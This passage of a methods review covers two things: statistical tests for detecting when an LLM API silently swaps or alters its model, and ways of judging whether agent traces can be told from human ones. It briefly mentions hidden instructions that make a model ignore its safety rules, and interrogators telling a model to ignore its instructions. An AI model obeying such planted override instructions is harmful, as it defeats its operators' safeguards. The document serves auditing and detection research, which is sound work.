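With 100 requests, 10 probes with 10 samples each do far better than 20 probes with five samples each. Even 60 probes reach only 69% with five samples each.

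The text-based Hamming and rank tests also rejected all 630 pairs, so these detection rates don't show that testing tool choices works better. Different models are also usually easier to tell apart than a model and its compressed copy. Testing tool choices did have an advantage when the researchers changed only a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds before the user's request. They gave five small models three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

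| Test | Rejections with only the system prompt changed (of 15) | Rejections of commercial endpoints (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 10 | 8 |
| Rank | 8 | 7 |
| Tool choice | 1 | 2 |

The first column counts false alarms about which model is running. The same rejections may well be correct if the question is whether two services respond alike, because a system prompt can change the responses. With only 15 comparisons, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 25%, even if the comparisons were independent.

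No one outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running. On five of them, the provider's count of prompt tokens was higher than it should have been, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The Hamming test rejected all five, but it also rejected three of the four endpoints with no sign of a hidden prompt, so hidden prompts can't explain all of its rejections.

Ignoring system prompts helps a test only if the auditor wants to know which model is running. Zhu and colleagues planted hidden instructions that make a model ignore its safety rules, and both the rank test and the Hamming test detected them reliably. A test of tool choices could miss such instructions if they changed what the model writes but not which tools it uses.

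### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor without the original weights can save a service's responses and compare later ones with them. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) notes that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. An average can also stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. The paper therefore repeats each question several times and counts a change as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times its measurement error. This rule would still flag about 5% of the questions on which performance had not changed, so an auditor who wants to identify which questions changed has to correct for multiple testing.

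*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough for frequent monitoring. It sends a service the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test averages them over several requests and runs a permutation test on the averages. In an experiment with altered copies of five open models, it separated changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the Hamming test. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied the log probabilities the test needs.

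The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. Testing that many endpoints every hour at the 5% level would produce about 227 false alarms a day even if no endpoint changed. They therefore flagged a change only when the difference exceeded a fixed minimum size and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Two providers answered the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details.

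*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output text alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied. At the lowest temperature, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the service then always returns the same token. To find such prompts, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers.

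One tied prompt isn't enough for a daily check with three requests, because even with no change, all three answers agree a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses do. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed above a threshold for at least four days. They found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days. In one of them, which Together AI's public log confirms, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

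The four-day rule prevents false alarms but delays detection, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring. Tied prompts may also stop being tied when the model changes, forcing the auditor to look for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this problem by using one fixed set of prompts for every service, before and after any change.

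### Significant differences that nobody cares about

One of the clearest rejections in these audits came from a missing space. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B on a commercial service with their own copy, and the Hamming test rejected in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%. One of the 37 changes in the hourly monitoring was probably just as superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

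How strongly a test rejects a model is also a poor guide to how much the difference matters in practice. On programming problems, the audit by Gao and colleagues rejected Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B in every repetition, yet that version solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision model. The half-precision model, which the audit accepted as legitimate, solved only 39%.

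Differences in recording conditions are harder to recognize when the reference is a group of people. An auditor who knows that two services run the same weights can conclude that a rejection comes from something other than the weights, and can often find the cause and remove it. But an agent and a group of people may differ in their behavior and in several recording conditions at once. The auditor can't rerun the people with one condition corrected, and a tiny p-value doesn't show which difference caused the rejection.

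Including harmless variation in the reference is part of the solution. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using several configurations they consider acceptable, such as different types of graphics processor, and flag only results outside that range. The equivalent for people is a baseline that compares reference groups recorded under different conditions with each other. Allowing for harmless variation reduces the test's power somewhat. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two types of processor, their method was less able to detect a small change in one model's temperature.

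An auditor can also make harmless changes to the human traces, such as removing spaces at the ends of messages. If the test distinguishes the altered traces from unaltered ones, the same kind of difference could make an agent fail. The auditor can then remove that difference from both the human and agent traces before comparing them.

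## Human judges and automated discriminators compared

A person who decides whether a trace came from an agent does the same job as a classifier, so an auditor can score both the same way. But a trained classifier has learned from labeled traces of agents and the reference population, while most human judges rely on a general idea of how people and AI behave and see only one or two traces at a time.

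### Single traces, pairs and response bias

In a single-item design, the judge labels one trace at a time as "person" or "agent". Let H be the share of human traces that the judge labels "person", and F the share of agent traces that the judge also labels "person". Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating a judge's ability from the judge's habits, combines the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

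c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. d′ is zero if the judge labels both groups "person" equally often, and it grows as the judge separates them better. The criterion c measures response bias and is negative for a judge who tends to answer "person".

Accuracy mixes ability with bias, as two invented judges show. Each sees equal numbers of human and agent traces.

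| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 |
| Rarely suspects AI | 93% | 69% | 62% | 1 |

The second judge is just as able as the first but sets a different threshold for suspicion.

F is also hard to interpret without H. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems and had 397 listeners judge the dialogues. They count a system as passing if listeners take it for a person more than half the time. But listeners to English dialogues labeled real people "human" 87% of the time, so a system at 50% would have a d′ of 1.1 and be fairly easy to recognize. In a single-item design, the benchmark should instead be the rate for real people. Listeners labeled the nine systems "human" only 7% to 31% of the time, so all nine failed by either standard.

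In a paired design, the judge sees one human trace and one agent trace and picks the human one. A general tendency to answer "person" no longer affects the result, but the auditor still has to randomize the order in case the judge favors the first trace. Comparing two traces is also easier than labeling one. If the judge's impressions of the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, the judge picks correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 1 that is 76%, while the same judge can label at most 69% of single traces correctly. Paired accuracy corresponds to a classifier's AUC, so comparing it with a classifier's accuracy on single traces overstates how well people do relative to the classifier.

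Human judges and automated discriminators both need logs from real people to compare with the agent's. In *UXSim*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2025) showed ten graduate students logs from two simulators of search engine users. The students rated one simulator 4.1 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 1.9. Because the students saw no logs from real people, the ratings show that they found the first simulator's logs plausible, but not whether they could tell those logs from real ones.

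### Sampling both judges and traces

The claim that people can't recognize an agent is about people and traces in general, so a study needs a good sample of each. Extra judges don't make up for too few traces. Suppose the share of judges who label a human trace "person" has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across traces, because some look more human than others. With 13 human traces, the average share has a standard error of 15/√13, or 4.2 points, even with a million judges. Likewise, a study with two judges shows only what those two people can do, even if they judge a thousand traces.

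The auditor can account for variation among both judges and traces by resampling them together in a bootstrap. When traces are plentiful, a better solution is to give each judge traces that no other judge sees.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which one was the human. Every game produced new conversations. No interrogator met the same persona-prompted model in more than one game, so no interrogator's habits could dominate that model's result.

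The most successful model was GPT-4.5 when prompted to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in 185 of 254 games (73%). With a minimal prompt, they picked the same model in 36% of games.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators are no better than chance at identifying the person, so GPT-4.5 clearly passed with a win rate of 73%. That rate is also clear evidence that GPT-4.5 behaved differently from the human participants, because a perfect copy of them would win half of its games. Reversing the interrogators' answers would correctly identify GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Its persona probably fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation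 went.

Llama 3.1 405B with the same persona came closer to 50%, but its result is less certain. With undergraduates as judges, it won 49 of 108 games, or 45% (95% interval 36% to 55%), so the undergraduates' true accuracy could be as high as 64%. With online workers as judges, the same model won 65% of games, so the verdict depends on the judges.

Judges who pay no attention score 50%, the same as attentive judges who can't tell the agent from a person. To rule out inattention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators correctly picked the person 77% of the time. Any study meant to show that judges perform at chance should include a similarly weak agent.

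The conversations lasted only five minutes, and the interrogators were undergraduates and online workers, not trained interrogators. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models still passed in a replication with 15-minute conversations, where interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. In its experiment with GPT-4, which followed Turing's instructions more closely, only one participant misidentified the model. The two results may not conflict, because the models and prompts differed. Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, as the human in only 22% of games.

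### Two claims of indistinguishability

In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes a language model write code like a struggling student, so that developers can test tutoring software on it. They showed 71 people 12 traces each, six from real students and six from BEAGLE. Each trace was an animated series of code snapshots.

The judges labeled 52.8% of the 852 traces correctly. They judged 62.2% of the real traces and 56.6% of BEAGLE's to be real, which gives a d′ of 0.15 and a bias of −0.24 (toward answering "real"). Unlike most researchers, Wang and colleagues ran an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.3 on d′. That margin corresponds to 56% accuracy on single traces for an unbiased judge, or 58% in a paired design. The test gave p = 0.038, and they conclude that people can't distinguish BEAGLE's traces from real ones.

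The evidence is more fragile than the p-value suggests. The standard error of 0.087 is correct only if all 852 judgments are independent, and an increase of about 8%, to 0.094, would have made the result nonsignificant. The real traces came from a pilot study with 13 sessions, so the judges rated each real session about 33 times on average, or more if the researchers used only some of the sessions. If real traces varied as much as in the earlier example, having only 13 of them would leave a standard error of about 0.11 in d′, however many people judged them. That alone would make the equivalence result nonsignificant, even without any variation among judges or among BEAGLE's own traces.

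Combining answers from judges with different biases also pushes d′ toward zero. Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1, but one usually answers "person" (H = 93%, F = 69%) and the other usually answers "agent" (H = 31%, F = 7%). Their combined rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of 0.62. Wang and colleagues computed d′ from the combined answers of all 71 people, so a typical judge may have separated the traces somewhat better than 0.15 suggests. Averaging each judge's d′ would avoid this, but with 12 traces per judge the individual values would be very noisy.

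The judges saw no traces from a weaker simulator comparable to ELIZA, so the result doesn't show that they could have recognized a bad one. BEAGLE writes whole functions at once, and software split these changes into small steps that resemble typing before the judges saw them. The viewer showed no timestamps. The result therefore concerns how the code develops after this editing, not BEAGLE's timing.

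A pooled measure in the same paper did show a difference between BEAGLE and real students. Wang and colleagues compared how often each was writing, debugging or checking code. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.31, where 0 means identical. This was the lowest of the ten methods tested, and the next lowest was 0.53. Part of the 0.31 may come from differences between tasks, because ten of the 23 real sessions took place in a block-based programming environment. Comparing real sessions with each other would show how much.

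Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, tested simulated users that replay real coding sessions with new coding agents. Four annotators saw a real and a simulated session side by side and picked the one they thought had the real user. Across 312 judgments of 156 pairs, they picked the simulated user 46% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. Because the interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, Wu and colleagues describe the sessions as generally indistinguishable to human evaluators.

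The same interval means the annotators' true accuracy could be anywhere from 48.4% to 59.5%. In a paired design, an accuracy of 59.5% corresponds to a d′ of 0.34. Wu and colleagues set no equivalence margin. With BEAGLE's margin, the result would be borderline.

The interval is also too narrow. It matches what 312 independent judgments would give, but there were only 52 tasks. Each real session apparently appeared in three pairs, one for each coding agent, and two annotators judged each pair. If judgments that share a real session have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, and the accuracy could be as high as 62%. With only four annotators, the study is weak evidence of how well other people would do. Someone who reads coding sessions every day might notice more, or a larger group might do worse.

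### People and machines on the same material

Comparisons between people and automated judges are most informative when both see the same traces. Li and colleagues asked nine AI models that accept audio to judge the dialogues in their test set, and also trained their own judge. The set contained 142 dialogues between people and 288 with a machine voice. Half of the 288 were conversations with voice systems, and half were scripts read by speech synthesizers. A judge who always answered "machine" would score 67%. The table gives d′ alongside accuracy for people and some of the models.

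| Judge | Accuracy | Human dialogues labeled "human" | Machine dialogues labeled "human" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 70% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 58% | 35% | 0.6 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 57% | 11% | 21% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained | 42% | 78% | 76% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 41% | 96% | 86% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, specially trained | 96% | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |

The nine untrained models averaged 45% accuracy, far below people. But accuracy is a poor way to rank them, because the test set contains twice as many machine dialogues as human ones. GPT-4o Audio has one of the lowest accuracies only because it called almost everything human. It separated the two kinds of dialogue about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy of the nine. SeaLLMs-Audio scored 57% by calling almost everything a machine, and it called machines human more often than it called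 people human.

Training made the largest difference. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni to predict people's ratings of each dialogue on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, emotional tone and excessive agreement, and then trained a simple classifier on the predicted ratings. This raised accuracy from near chance to 96%, well above that of people. More ordinary fine-tuning reached only 57%. The synthesized scripts were absent from the training data, and the ratings-based judge recognized 93% of them, compared with 10% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

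Some of the trained judge's success may come from recording conditions, because Li and colleagues recorded the conversations with voice systems in a studio but took many of the human dialogues from older collections. To check this, they tested the judge on 192 dialogues from three other sources, including noisy telephone calls, and it was 97% accurate. They also removed many human dialogues in which the speakers interrupted each other, because the voice systems can't yet do this. A test with ordinary human conversation would therefore probably be easier for every judge.

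People and programs can also disagree because they detect different things. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) examines how the method of choosing each next word affects detection. One method, top-k sampling, allows only the k most likely words. This prevents the odd choices that give a text away to a reader, but it leaves statistical abnormalities that a program detects easily. Excerpts several sentences long still fooled expert raters more than 30% of the time. The language models studied are obsolete, but the mechanism still applies when a developer tunes an agent on human approval alone, because such tuning removes the faults people see and may add others that they don't.

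Automated detectors can sometimes use evidence that human judges don't see. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for online survey respondents who had used a language model to write their answers. Two researchers rated the text of the answers, while automatic rules flagged respondents who both copied long passages from the survey and pasted text into it, or who admitted using AI. The rules flagged 80% of the respondents the raters suspected, as well as 11 whom the raters accepted as genuine. Nobody knows which respondents used AI, so these disagreements don't show which method was right.

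The same survey suggests that human reference samples may contain AI responses. The rules flagged 8% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. If 84% of an auditor's "human" traces came from the same model as the agent's, a perfect detector would appear to be right only 58% of the time, and the agent would look almost human.

Language models that only read traces are inexpensive judges, but their agreement with people is no evidence that they would notice differences people miss. Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate how realistic each simulated student was, after confirming that its ratings agreed substantially with human ones (a weighted kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model can stand in for human raters. To find out whether it also notices differences they miss, the auditor has to test it on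 traces whose source is known.

### Experts in the task and experts in AI

A judge may be an expert in the task without being good at recognizing AI output, or the reverse. In the BEAGLE study, graduate students and professionals were no better than beginners at recognizing simulated students. This is weak evidence because only about five of the 71 judges (7%) were beginners, and only 5% were educators.

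Some judges noticed two useful clues. BEAGLE wrote long explanatory comments, which real students rarely do in a timed task, and it loaded a mathematics library before needing it. A programmer would not necessarily know that students don't do these things. A teacher who has watched many beginners, or someone who has read a lot of AI-written code, seems more likely to notice.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI helps judges. In the speech study, listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, while education made little difference. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge about language models or of how often interrogators used chatbots. One possible reason for the difference is that the voice systems shared obvious habits, such as thanking and praising too much, which a frequent user would recognize.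 The persona prompt gave the text models a style that frequent users of chatbots don't normally see.

Both studies measured familiarity by self-report. An auditor who wants expert judges can get them more reliably by showing people labeled traces from the agent and the reference population before the test. The comparison with a classifier is then fairer, because the human judges have also learned from labeled examples, although fewer of them.

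### Judges that ask questions

An interactive judge can test the agent in situations that never arose in a recorded trace. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange or used a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few interrogators tried this, and most made small talk. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about them.

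*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human interrogator with a language model. This judge talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be a copy of the judge or a different model imitating it, and then classifies the partner as one or the other. The imitator passes if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

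In 2,160 conversations among nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, averaging 81% accuracy, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 77%. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator but judged correctly only 55% of the time.

Longer conversations helped only good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. When Gemini imitated the small model Ministral 8B, Ministral was almost always fooled, however long the conversation. If an agent passes with a weak judge, that is little evidence that it behaves like the reference population, and giving the judge more time may not help.

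Mitropolsky and colleagues distinguish this kind of success from statistical indistinguishability, which requires the two agents to respond alike in every possible context. Nobody can test every context, so an interactive judge searches for a revealing one. In their extreme example, every copy of a model stores the same password, and an imitator without it fails as soon as the judge asks for it. Recorded traces would reveal the difference only if someone in them had asked for the password.

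The imitator can also prepare. When Gemini could question a real copy of Claude beforehand, Claude could hardly tell Gemini's imitation from a real copy. In other pairs, preparation made the imitation worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated details of the one copy it had questioned.

These judges mostly knew what to look for, since the target was a copy of themselves. They often tested for a model's typical style or how it talks about itself, and 63% of the classifiable conversations included a question about science, logic, code or facts. The method suits an auditor whose reference is a trusted model, but its results don't show how well the same judges would recognize an imitation of a person.

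### Small differences that add up

A judge may be unable to detect an agent from a single trace even though the agent is easy to detect from many. Suppose that an agent's pauses and people's pauses are normally distributed with the same spread, but the agent's are longer by 0.15 standard deviations on average. For one trace, d′ is 0.15, the same as for the judges of BEAGLE. If the judge instead receives n independent traces from the same source, the standard deviation of the average pause is smaller by a factor of √n, so d′ becomes 0.15√n.

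| Traces judged together | d′ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 65% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 99% |

These figures assume that the judge knows both distributions. An auditor who has to estimate them from labeled samples needs about 700 traces per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test. Detecting a d′ of exactly 0.3, the edge of BEAGLE's margin, would take about 175 traces per group. Whether an agent is close enough to people therefore depends on the purpose.

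People can't do this averaging by reading, because a judge who looks at 400 traces one at a time won't remember pause lengths to a fraction of a second. Asking 400 people about one trace doesn't help either. It averages out the judges' errors, but the verdict still rests on a single observation of the agent, which may be unusual.

Tiredness may make human judges worse in long sessions. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people became better at judging news articles over the first 15 to 20 items and worse after about 30. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. It describes 1,054 participants who judged at least five items each, which would give at least 5,270 judgments, but it analyzes only 2,318. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so if judgments were spread evenly, only about 46 concerned human writing. This is too few to support the paper's main conclusion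 that people can't tell human writing from machine writing, and the finding on fatigue needs confirmation.

Fatigue can't explain the BEAGLE result, since each judge saw only 12 traces. It could have affected the annotators of *SWE-Together*, who made an average of 78 judgments each about long coding sessions. An auditor can check for fatigue by randomizing the order of the traces and comparing accuracy early and late in the judging session.

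### Choosing a discriminator

Human judges are the right choice when the question is whether people will notice the agent. If a company wants to know whether customers will realize they are talking to an agent, it should recruit customers as judges, give them the time and information they would normally have, and report H and F separately. A classifier that detects the agent from the timing of its keystrokes is irrelevant if customers never see keystrokes. For fraud detection, the judges should be people with a reason to be suspicious and some practice at recognizing AI.

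When an agent stands in for a population, as a simulated user does, the developer needs tests on pooled traces. Fooling people is neither necessary for the simulation to work nor enough to make it accurate. Classifiers separated simulated chat users from real ones with more than 90% accuracy, although a person reading one of those chats might well have found it natural. GPT-4.5's single persona could pass as human every time and still lack the variety of a population.

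A prompted language model is useful for quickly sorting many versions of an agent, provided that the auditor has measured the model's d′ on labeled traces of the same kind. A claim that an agent behaves much like the reference population should not rest on this model alone, because a trained classifier is likely to detect more differences.

After a classifier succeeds, people can still read its most confident cases and look for a trivial cause. If human judges do better than the classifier on the same traces, its features are missing something, and the judges' explanations may show what. Those explanations need testing on new traces, because judges can be wrong about their own methods. One of BEAGLE's judges described a sensible way of spotting AI but was right on only 33% of traces.
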